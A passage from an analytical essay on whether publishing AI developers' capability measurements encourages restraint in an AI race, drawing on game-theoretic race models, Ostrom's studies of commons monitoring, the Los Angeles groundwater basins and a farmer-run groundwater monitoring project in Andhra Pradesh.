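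Timely measurement helps by reducing k, and cartels that share output data do so for much the same reason. But a developer that publishes its loss only when it releases a model leaves a long gap between disclosures, and at OpenAI's 2026 pace it could cross most of Pachocki's range unseen in six months. Even immediate detection makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it, because racing is still the best reply if each developer expects the other to race from the start.

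The condition also assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once its rival responds. If it instead keeps a lead worth W per period, where W is more than P, then W replaces P in the formula. If W is 2, the right-hand side rises to two thirds, and with a four-period delay d must be at least about 0.90. If W is 3, the same as the payoff from mutual restraint, the right-hand side is 1 and no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The rival can still retaliate, but too late to deter cheating. This is a serious problem for AI if a lead of a few months lets a company automate its research and pull further ahead.

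*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full-speed development. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag, when the other deploys a model. A firm that secretly races builds a lead during the lag and keeps it afterwards. If safety advances at half of full speed, a one-year lag gives it a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development.

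How much this lag matters depends on the risk of disaster. At low risk, racing pays even if the rival sees it immediately. At high risk, the firms can sustain pacing however long the lag. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the lag is below a limit, which rises quite sharply with risk. The formula gives a limit about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 per unit of time as when it is 0.6, using the profit, discount and safety rates from one of the paper's examples and assuming a constant risk of disaster for firms ahead of safety.

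Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar case for agreements between states, since verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead. This is probably the best theoretical argument for sharing measurements. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, and OpenAI's July breach showed that this assumption is too optimistic.

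### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

An older model supports the opposite conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

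A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its safety level once, and each choice is the best reply to the others. A higher μ makes skill count for more in the race and cutting corners for less.

The model has three information settings. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own; each may know only its own; or all may know everyone's. For two teams with maximum enmity, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

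| Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has no reason to think it is behind, so all teams choose the same safety level, which is μ divided by the product of e and the number of teams, capped at 1. A team that knows its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9 and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The stronger team still wins, so the winner is very unsafe only when both teams are weak.

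When everyone knows all the capabilities, the danger depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e. If the leader's safety is any higher, the runner-up gains by overtaking, so the leader goes no higher than that. Two strong teams can now be very dangerous if their capabilities are close.

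Suppose μ is 2, enmity is 1 and the two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10%. If both teams publish their capabilities, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. This example illustrates the argument that disclosure can speed a race.

Disclosure reduces the danger if the gap is wide. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%, because the leader learns that it has time to be careful. Across all possible pairs, the harm from close races outweighs this benefit when enmity is high and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when μ, the importance of capability, is 1 (a 42% chance of disaster against 56%), but more dangerous when μ is 2 (23% against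 19%). The number of teams can matter more than any of these factors. With five teams, maximum enmity and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is between 60% and 67% whatever the teams know about capabilities, so secrecy offers little protection.

### Why later models disagree

The most questionable assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that the best score always wins. Research involves luck, and a company that cuts corners can still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but add a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race. A competitor with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

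$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) If one of two equally capable states sets its safety level 0.1 below the other's, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, to 65% when m is 6 and to 88% when m is 20. As m becomes very large, the model approaches the older one.

This changes what happens when rivals discover that they are level. Each then chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of m and enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both take full precautions if m is 2, but their safety level drops to 0.37 if m is 6 and to 0.11 if m is 20. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. The older model's curse therefore depends heavily on small leads being decisive.

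Cold War cases illustrate this. The Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, put new effort into its own delayed programme. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress on long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they are a handful chosen to illustrate it. The missile case is perhaps most useful as a warning about self-reported figures, because the Soviet claims were false and provoked the build-up they were meant to discourage.

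Decisiveness may itself depend on what people publish. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states treat a race as more decisive once they become confident about how research will progress. Early estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily and secrecy grew. Pachocki's graph could have a similar effect, because it suggests that lower loss will reliably bring new abilities. Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational.

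A wide gap doesn't always reduce the risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rivals who decide when to deploy a risky technology. If they are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use the technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of related work by the same group, a larger gap increases the risk when rivals are very hostile. A company that expects to be ruined if it loses may gamble because the published figures show it far behind.

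Faster information can also weaken restraint when developers distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Two sensible firms could agree to stop on the same day, but if each can soon check whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it has checked. If both do this, neither stops.

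In one example, each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8% chance of being sensible. A joint stop can still work if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a sensible rival will follow quickly enough. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make matters worse, although a large one would help. The numbers are illustrative, but the temptation to wait for a rival to stop first is realistic.

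### Publishing capability and publishing care

In the race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, teams know each other's capabilities but still have to predict how careful the others will be. A developer could instead publish evidence of its precautions, such as how well its staff supervise AI agents or whether it has delayed a training run until a safety test is ready. This evidence would help rivals predict how careful the developer will be.

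In the older model, suppose two developers are 0.2 apart in capability and their enmity is 0.5. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster and expected payoffs of 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the laggard. Both would do better if both took full precautions, because the leader would then win safely and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

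However, the laggard could promise full precautions, secretly cut its safety level to just under 0.8, overtake the leader and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader could detect this by seeing the laggard's precautions, but not by knowing its capability. If the leader could also respond before the race ended, the laggard's expected payoff would fall back to 0.2 and it would have no reason to cheat. Evidence of precautions can therefore support an agreement that capability scores alone cannot.

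Visible restraint can also invite exploitation. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses for safety and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A developer that announces a long delay may reassure one rival and encourage another to race. Developers therefore have good reason to make their restraint conditional on what others do, and to publish evidence of it that rivals can check quickly.

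The two kinds of disclosure overlap in proposals for pacing, because the precaution is to develop more slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability directly shows whether it has kept to the agreed pace. Pachocki's common limits are meant to work the same way. For real developers the overlap is only partial, because a flat loss curve does not prove restraint, and a company can stay below the limit while supervising its agents badly.

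### What the models can and cannot show

Formal models can show what follows from certain assumptions, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The models provide counterexamples both to the claim that more transparency always makes a race safer and to the claim that it always makes a race more dangerous. They also help identify what to find out about AI developers: whether they expect to share the harm from a disaster, how much a short lead is worth to them and how quickly they could detect a broken promise.

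No one has measured the payoffs, enmity or decisiveness of the race between AI companies, so the discount factor of 0.84 and the switch at m = 6 are results from invented examples. Where both restraint and racing are stable, the models also can't predict which will happen. That may depend on who moves first, what the companies' leaders think of each other and whether they have kept smaller promises before.

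In the basic version of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, so a higher risk makes firms stop sooner. This conclusion reverses when Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger persists after everyone has stopped. Firms then weigh the profit from continuing against the risk it adds, and a uniformly higher level of danger makes them race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. Alarming measurements could therefore make developers stop sooner or race for longer, depending on whether they think stopping would still make them safe.

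Most of the models have only two players, and several treat the progress of safety research as fixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges both limits in its own model and adds that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information in their model arrives from outside, whereas real competitors choose what to reveal. They also leave out agreements, which the published measurements are supposed to support, and suggest that information may play a different role when competitors can make them. Armstrong and colleagues similarly warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building the trust an agreement needs.

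The players in these models are also single decision-makers, with no staff, customers or government to put pressure on them. Such pressure could encourage restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, by reducing the payoff from racing.

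## What Ostrom found about monitoring in long-lived commons

People who share pastures, forests and canals have faced these choices for centuries, with neighbours who can watch them and courts that can fine them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom asked why some groups had kept a common-pool resource productive while others had ruined theirs. The groups that lasted all put much effort into monitoring and did most of it themselves.

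### Fourteen cases and eight principles

Ostrom and her colleagues searched thousands of case studies and kept those in which a researcher had done long fieldwork and recorded the rules, people's behaviour and the results. The successful groups included farmers near Valencia in Spain, who approved written rules for two canals in 1435, and residents of Törbel, a Swiss village, who founded an association in 1483 to regulate their alpine pasture.

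The rules themselves differed so much from place to place that they could not explain why the groups lasted. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features, and listed eight "design principles":

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
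4. Monitors check the resource and the users, and they either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Rule-breakers face graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments let users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own part within a larger organisation.

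In her final comparison, Ostrom rates six of the 14 entries as robust, three as fragile and five as failures. None of the failures met more than three of her design principles. Monitoring was present in all nine robust or fragile cases and in one of the five failures.

That one failure was Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka. Its fishers took turns casting large nets from the beach, in an order so well understood that an anthropologist saw no dispute about it in two years. But nobody enforced a legal limit on the number of nets, which grew from 32 in 1933 to about 100. In 1971 the average net went into the water only seven times. The fishers could see that everyone was keeping to the order, but this did not stop newcomers from using up the profits.

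### Neighbours as guards

Monitoring often took little extra effort because people did it while using the resource. On a Valencian canal, farmers take water in a fixed order. Each may take as much as he needs, provided he wastes none, but a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives must wait for the next round. The next farmer in line is therefore usually waiting nearby, where he can see whether the farmer ahead of him takes too long. The farmer ahead can also see whether the next one starts early.

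How easy monitoring is depends on the rule. Fishers in a Canadian port divided their waters into zones by the gear a boat carried, which anyone could see from another boat. Checking the size of each catch would have taken much more effort. AI developers can similarly learn a lot about a rival's model by using it, but only after its release. A limit on release would be fairly easy to monitor but would miss internal use, while a limit on training would cover more but be much harder to check.

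Where users could not watch each other closely enough, they appointed guards. Valencian farmers elected an official who had to farm land on the same canal and who employed men to patrol it. In some Japanese villages, pairs of riders patrolled the common forest and could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught. These guards had a personal reason to look for offenders, and they could lose their jobs if the villagers thought they were slacking.

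Records of fines survive from Castellón, a Spanish town with an irrigation system like Valencia's. Guards and farmers reported 441 offences in 1443 and 499 in 1486, and farmers made about a third of the accusations. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water, so the roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8% of 25,000 chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts in four, the true rate was only about 3%. The estimate is rough because the records omit thefts that nobody noticed, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for cheating to have been normal.

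The usual fine was a few pennies, far less than stolen water could be worth in a dry season. Economists had also assumed that nobody would bother to monitor, because the person who monitors does the work while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom explained both the small fines and the monitoring by arguing that many users are willing to follow a rule as long as most others do. These users benefit from monitoring because they need to know whether others are complying. When someone is fined, even a little, the offender learns that someone is watching, and everyone else learns that they are not fools to comply. This resembles the assurance game, with monitoring giving users confidence that others will comply.

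Ostrom had never come across a commons that worked like the repeated game described earlier, in which a single violation ends cooperation for good. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village stole wood from the common forest, and almost everyone knew it. They kept their thefts small and the inspectors said nothing, because all of them expected the hardship to pass. In another village, where one breach of a dike could do great harm, every adult man patrolled at night during a severe drought, including the official guards. Nobody trusted the guards to resist temptation either. If a few months' lead in AI is worth as much as some people think, developers' situation is closer to the second village's, and small penalties after the fact would not be enough.

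Who the guards answered to also matters for AI. A Valencian farmer could not on his own dismiss a guard who had caught him, because the guard worked for all the farmers on the canal. A developer's internal safety team answers only to that developer. An outside evaluator also answers to the developer to some extent if the developer can redact its report, as Anthropic redacted METR's.

### Watching the users and watching the resource

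Ostrom's fourth principle combined monitoring the users, including how much each takes and whether each does their share of the work, with monitoring the resource, such as the level of an aquifer or the number of fish. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) proposed separating the two.

Farmers who share an aquifer need to measure both the water table and how much each of them pumps. If they track only the water table, they can see from its fall that they are pumping too much in total, and may agree that somebody should cut back, but they won't know who is responsible. If they only meter each farmer's pumping, they may keep to quotas that are far too high because they don't know how much the aquifer can bear.

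Cox and colleagues cite some evidence that monitoring the resource helps. Among four American oyster fisheries, the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. In a comparison of three groundwater systems, irrigators who measured the aquifer themselves shared more information and were better prepared than a community that relied on several outside authorities for its data. These comparisons are too small to be more than suggestive.

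With AI, the equivalent of the water level is the gap between what the most capable models can do and people's ability to understand and control them. Tests of dangerous capabilities and of whether models can evade monitoring provide evidence about this gap. Figures on a developer's computing power, or on how closely its staff supervise AI agents, describe a user. Pretraining loss also mainly describes a user, since it shows how far one company has gone, but the lowest published value shows roughly where the frontier is. Pachocki's proposal needs both kinds of measurement because it limits loss and makes lifting that limit depend on people's ability to monitor AI.

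### The Los Angeles basins

The best-documented case of people creating such a system from nothing comes from the groundwater basins beneath Los Angeles, which Ostrom had studied for her doctorate. In the first half of the twentieth century, cities, water companies and landowners there raced to pump water. Californian law made the race worse, because a pumper's right to water could depend on how much it had taken and for how long. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later. Nobody knew how much the others were taking, or a basin's safe yield, the amount it could supply each year without running down.

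Raymond Basin, the smallest of the three that Ostrom describes in detail, had been losing water since 1913. The city of Pasadena, which pumped as much as everyone else combined, tried and failed to negotiate a voluntary cut. In 1937 it sued the other users, and the court asked a state agency to study the basin. The agency reported in 1943 that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin with a safe yield of 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had agreed to proportional cuts that would reduce pumping by about a quarter overall, and the judge made the agreement binding in 1944.

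West Basin borders the Pacific, and by the early 1940s seawater was getting into wells near the coast. Many pumpers inland thought this was a local problem. In 1944 a geological survey found no natural barrier that would stop the sea from spoiling the whole basin. The pumpers formed an association to share technical information, and three of them sued the rest in 1945. The state's study put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet, but by 1952 the users were taking 90,000. Even those who favoured cuts would not accept a reduction of two thirds.

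A committee of lawyers and engineers drafted an interim agreement to reduce use. Its engineers thought users could manage a cut of 25% to 30% without serious harm, so the agreement based each user's cut on its 1949 entitlement. No signatory had to cut anything until the holders of 80% of those rights had signed and the court had approved, so a company could sign without fear of being the only one to cut back. By November 1954, the holders of 82.5% had signed.

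The users of Central Basin watched all this and went through the same process faster. They paid a private firm to survey the basin and negotiated the main terms before going to court.

| | Raymond Basin | West Basin | Central Basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 32 parties to the suit | about 500 parties | about 750 well owners |
| Lawsuit to final judgment | 1937–1944 | 1945–1961 | 1962–1965 |
| First agreed cut | about 25% | about 29% | 20% |
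| Estimated cost of the case | about $300,000 | $3 million | $450,000 |

In each basin the court appointed a watermaster, an official who monitors the agreement. Each year, every user reports how much it pumped and receives a list of how much all the others pumped. Several agencies cross-check the records, and the watermaster can test the meters. The users pay two thirds of the cost and can ask the court for a different watermaster. In 1985 the service cost $3.00 per acre-foot of water rights in Raymond Basin and $2.40 in West Basin, or about 1% of the price of imported water.

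The watermaster avoided acting as a policeman. When the Moneta Water Company pumped more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster described the company's conduct over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon began to comply. Ostrom found an insignificant level of breaches over the three basins' combined 107 years of operation.

### What the figures did and what the court did

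Moneta is about the closest these cases come to showing published measurement producing restraint. But the company also knew that any holder of water rights could take it to court, so the episode doesn't show what exposure alone would have done.

In West Basin, the 1944 survey changed people's minds about the danger and led to the association and the lawsuit, but it did not end the race to pump. Pumping was still at 90,000 acre-feet eight years later, and it fell only once there was an agreement the court could enforce. The city of Hawthorne had the same information as everyone else but refused to sign. It kept increasing its pumping, which lowered the water beneath its neighbours, until the final judgment ordered it to stop.

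The court also changed what would happen if talks failed. A judge would now divide the water, with no user sure of doing well, whereas before the lawsuits everyone would have gone on pumping. Fixed shares then removed the incentive to pump just to build up a legal claim, and the annual figures now showed whether each user had stayed within its share. AI developers have no agreed shares, so a reader of OpenAI's loss curve can see that the company is moving fast but not that it has broken a promise. There is also no court with authority over all the developers.

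Neighbouring San Bernardino County also had courts, but its water users and officials had no agreed facts to bring to them. In 1964 the local water agency for the Mojave area called overuse of its basins an "unquestionable fact", but according to a state report, two of the larger basins were not overused. The agency went to court two years later, although users had no association in which to discuss the dispute. It suspended the case in 1974 after a long political fight, and nobody had limited pumping by the time Ostrom wrote. The area was also much larger and more divided than the Los Angeles basins, so the dispute over data was probably only part of the reason pumping remained unlimited.

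The West Basin settlement is less encouraging for AI in one respect, because it based shares on pumping in 1949 instead of 1944 and so rewarded companies that kept increasing their pumping after the lawsuit began. The California Water Service Company, which had helped start the case and then held its own pumping steady, was worse off as a result. AI developers would have the same reason to hurry if they expected a future limit to be based on each developer's position when it took effect.

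The final judgment also allowed about 64,000 acre-feet a year, more than twice the safe yield. The users made up the difference by taxing themselves to buy imported water and by helping to create a barrier of fresh water along the coast. Honest measurement and a binding agreement had produced a cut that users could bear, but it was well short of what the basin needed. For AI, the closest equivalent to imported water is safety research, which could raise the level of capability that developers can safely reach, but they can't order a set amount of it.

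### Larger comparisons

Fourteen cases are too few to show much about any one principle. Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and drew 77 cases of communities managing a shared resource. They recorded whether each community had succeeded and which principles it met, leaving a blank where the original study was unclear.

| | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
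| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

Ten communities failed despite having monitors. In only one of them were the monitors users or accountable to users, which supports Ostrom's emphasis on accountability. Two forests in Nepal illustrate the difference. In one, villagers paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over them, and people were starting to take too much wood.

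The percentages probably overstate the support for the principles somewhat. The reviewers could judge accountability in only 38 of the 77 cases, and researchers may describe monitors more fully when they have found a success. Researchers may also mean different things by success. Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, point out that the field has no agreed definition and that what helps the resource may hurt some of the people who use it. The gaps in the table are large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of them.

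Gibson, Williams and Ostrom made a stronger claim, based on research on forests. In an early conference version of *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), they argued that regular monitoring and sanctioning are necessary for success, whatever the users or the resource are like. "Necessary" may be too strong, since three communities in the review by Cox and colleagues succeeded without monitors. In *Forest commons and local enforcement* (2008), Chhatre and Agrawal used data from nine countries and found that forests with more local enforcement were more likely to regenerate. The relationship was strong but complex, and it held after they allowed for the size of the forest and the user group, the forest's commercial importance and people's joint efforts to improve it.

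Counting principles one at a time can mislead if they work only together, as suggested by Mawelle, which had monitoring but no limit on nets. Baggio, Barnett, Perez-Ibara and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, examined which principles occurred together in 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry, and which combinations led to social and ecological success. They treat the outcome as depending on the local combination of institutions, people and environment. A developer that copied only the published figures from Los Angeles would leave out most of that combination.

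### Survivors and causes

Ostrom chose her oldest cases because they had survived, and someone who studies only survivors can easily mistake a habit they share for the cause of their survival. If the villages that ruined their forests had also employed guards, guards would not explain why other forests survived. She partly met this objection by adding failures, and Cox and colleagues included many more. But Ostrom derived the principles from the successes before applying them to the failures, and she knew how every case had turned out. She called the list "still quite speculative" and did not claim that the principles were necessary.

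It is harder to tell whether monitoring produces cooperation or follows from it. People who already trust each other may find it easy to agree on guards. Critics cited by Cox and colleagues argue that the real cause of cooperation is community members' vulnerability to one another, and that communities with this trait are the ones able to meet Ostrom's principles. A study of water management in Zimbabwe found people who preferred to spend their time reaching consensus rather than imposing penalties.

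Simple comparisons of commons with and without monitoring may understate its effect as well as exaggerate it. In a study of 95 community-managed forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble.

The groundwater users in Los Angeles were cities, oil companies and water suppliers with conflicting interests, not a close community. They began by racing to pump water and suing each other. Cooperation and monitoring grew together in small steps over about two decades. This is good evidence that rivals can build such a system without much trust to start with, but it cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of the other changes that came with it. Randomised trials, in which researchers decide which communities monitor, can do that better.

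Several critics doubt that lessons from villages apply to national or global problems. Cox and colleagues say they have no empirical answer, because they reviewed only resources managed by communities.

Across these cases, monitoring tended to go with restraint when:

- the group could keep newcomers from taking whatever its members left;
- users had a common account of the state of the resource as well as of each other's use;
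- each user had a definite share, turn or limit to compare with the figures;
- users could detect a breach quickly and at little cost;
- the monitors were users, or answered to the users as a group;
- users expected most of the others to comply, and did not have to go first alone;
- small penalties came first, with something stronger behind them.

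## Farmer-run groundwater monitoring in Andhra Pradesh

Between 2003 and 2013, thousands of farmers in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh measured their own groundwater and posted the results in their villages. They remained free to choose their crops, and no court or committee told them to pump less. The Andhra Pradesh Farmer-Managed Groundwater Systems project was the largest and longest-running scheme of its kind in India. It comes closer than the Los Angeles basins to testing the effect of shared self-measurement without an enforceable agreement. Evaluators agree that the farmers learned a great deal but disagree about whether they pumped less as a result.

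### From drilling wells to measuring them

The project grew out of a Dutch government scheme to pump more water, which began in 1995 and paid for borewells (narrow drilled wells) for poor farmers in seven drought-prone districts. Reddy, Pavelic and Reddy (2021), in *Participatory Management and Sustainable Use of Groundwater*, count 3,462 new irrigation facilities serving about 14,000 families. By 1999 the water table appeared to be falling, and staff began training farmers to measure it. When the drilling scheme ended in 2003, the local charities involved kept measuring. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, took over the Dutch money in 2004, with a budget of about $6.8 million, according to FAO's *Andhra Pradesh Farmer Managed Groundwater Systems* (2008). A smaller phase with other donors continued the work until 2013.

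The state government could not itself control pumping. Indian landowners control the water beneath their land, and Andhra Pradesh had at least 1.74 million borewells, according to the World Bank's *Deep Wells and Prudence* (2010). From 2004 farmers had free electricity for pumping, though the government rationed it to about seven hours a day. A 2002 state law required a permit for each new well. It did not cover pumping from existing wells and was cumbersome to enforce, according to the water specialist Frank van Steenbergen in *Developing Models for Community-Based Ground Water Management in Andhra Pradesh (India)*.

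Most of the project area lies on granite and similar hard rock, which holds water only in its weathered and cracked upper layers. These aquifers fill quickly during the monsoon, from about June to October, and empty quickly when farmers irrigate their dry-season crop over the winter. A farmer who plants too much can therefore run out of water before the harvest.

### The crop water budget

Project staff divided the area into 63 hydrological units, or small drainage basins, each with about 400 households that used groundwater. Groundwater users in 555 villages formed committees, and the committees in each basin joined into a network.

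Unpaid volunteers took the measurements after passing a four-module course. The project gave them a probe to measure water depth, and a stopwatch and marked bucket to time how fast a pump delivered water. Every two weeks they measured the water level in 2,026 observation wells, about one per square kilometre. They also recorded daily rainfall at more than 190 stations. They wrote the results on boards in prominent places in their villages. Groups of 25 to 30 farmers also met every two weeks in "farmer water schools" to learn how their aquifer worked and how to grow crops with less water.

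Each autumn, before the dry-season planting, the farmers in each basin drew up a crop water budget. They multiplied the rainfall by the area and by a standard percentage for the local rock to estimate how much rain had reached the aquifer. They subtracted what the monsoon-season crops had used and added what they expected from winter rain. The committees then asked farmers what they planned to plant, and multiplied the area of each crop by the depth of water it needed.

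Suppose, with invented numbers, that a basin has 2.7 million cubic metres of groundwater available. Its farmers plan to grow 200 hectares of rice, which needs 1,200 millimetres of water, and 300 hectares of black gram, a pulse that needs 300 millimetres. The rice would take 2.4 million cubic metres and the black gram 0.9 million, so the basin would be 0.6 million short. Replacing a third of the rice with black gram would close the gap.

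Facilitators announced the result at a meeting for the whole basin, which could draw thousands of people, and demonstrated ways to save water. Each farmer then decided individually how to respond. The project set no quotas, limits on wells, bans on water-intensive crops or penalties, and it paid no subsidies of its own to farmers who used less. The communities didn't set a collective target either. The project therefore had extensive monitoring, like the long-lived commons Ostrom studied, but lacked the shares, limits and fines that those commons also used.

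### The early evaluations

FAO sent four experts to assess the project in September 2008. According to the project's figures, about 7,000 people attended the budget meetings in 2005 and about 12,000 in each of the next two years. The share of them who then changed their crops fell from 82% in the first year to 74% in the second and 70% in the third. The share who took up specific water-saving techniques was lower but rose from 20% to 44%. The evaluators called the project a breakthrough and urged Indian governments to adopt its approach.

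The evaluators visited for only twelve days and had no time to interview farmers outside the project. FAO had also been a donor to the project it was evaluating. The evaluators did question how the project had calculated its savings of water, fertiliser and other inputs, and were not really satisfied with the answers. They also doubted that the project alone had caused the changes in crops. But they were too generous about the aquifers. They wrote that water balances had stabilised and improved in every unit, while their own annex shows one unit going from a surplus of 0.7 million cubic metres in 2005–06 to a deficit of 2.5 million two years later.

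The World Bank used a broader design, commissioning a survey of more than 900 farming households inside and outside the project area during the dry season of 2007–08 and checking some of the crop data against satellite images. It reported that dry-season pumping had fallen consistently over three years in 42% of the units and intermittently in another 51%, and had risen in only 7%. These figures evidently came from the project's own records, since the survey covered only ten units. Over two years, farmers in the project area cut their dry-season rice by 43%, while the area under dry-season rice grew by 5% statewide.

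They did not become poorer by doing so. The net value of their field crops per acre rose in all seven of the project areas surveyed, by between 6% and 112%. It rose in one of three nearby areas outside the project and fell in the other two. This comparison is somewhat biased in the project's favor, because in each of these three places the project farmers had earned more per acre to begin with. The World Bank thought the project might be the world's first large-scale success in community groundwater management, but stressed that the results were preliminary.

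### Why a farmer might hold back

The World Bank's explanation was that farmers acted out of self-interest. Hard rock holds little water at depth, so drilling deeper often fails to find more, and a farmer who plants too much rice may lose the crop. The water budget let farmers judge that risk while they could still choose another crop. When the survey asked which of 14 factors influenced their dry-season planting, farmers named information about groundwater most often.

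Farmers also said that a neighbour's water-intensive crops would not change their own plans. One remarked that such a neighbour "will need to borrow more from the moneylender next year". If that attitude was typical, restraint benefited each farmer whatever the neighbours did, so the farmers faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, and the project did not have to overcome free-riding. The World Bank doubted that the approach would work on vast aquifers of sand and silt, where farmers can keep pumping from a falling water table for many years before it ruins them.

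A computer simulation that the World Bank commissioned fits this explanation less well. In the simulation of Siddyapalli, a project village, the simulated farmers did not change their crops significantly unless the modellers gave them a separate reason to reduce their demand for water. Real farmers may have had such a reason, perhaps from the project's teaching that groundwater belongs to everyone, or the risk of crop failure may have been too low in the model.

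Van Steenbergen offers a closer test of the budget itself. He used project data from 22 units that had complete records for three years, and compared the crops farmers had planned before each budget meeting with those they grew afterwards. Added up over the three years, his figures are:

| Budget forecast | Number of forecasts | Crops grown needed less water than planned | Crops grown needed more water than planned |
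|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 51 | 32 (63%) | 19 (37%) |
| Surplus | 15 | 12 (80%) | 3 (20%) |

Van Steenbergen focuses on the forecasts of a shortage, after which farmers cut their water use in 50% of the units in the first year, 71% in the second and 63% in the third. He takes this as a sign that they were learning to use the method. But farmers cut their use even more often, 80% of the time, after forecasts of a surplus, when they had no need to. There were only 15 such forecasts, so the difference between 63% and 80% may be chance. Still, if the budget were driving the cuts, they should have been much more common after forecasts of a shortage. Farmers may have announced bigger plans than they could carry out, whatever the forecast.

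The three-year trend is more favourable. All the units that began with a shortage reduced their share of water-intensive crops, and their water tables rose. Half of them almost gave up dry-season rice. Units that began with a surplus did not make similar changes. But farmers short of water have good reason to grow less rice even without seeing a budget. Van Steenbergen notes that farmers in the region generally sowed less after a poor monsoon.

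### The 2021 review

Reddy and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies, analysed official data for five of the seven districts, and visited five villages in two hydrological units five years after the project closed. They also talked to people in neighbouring villages that had not taken part.

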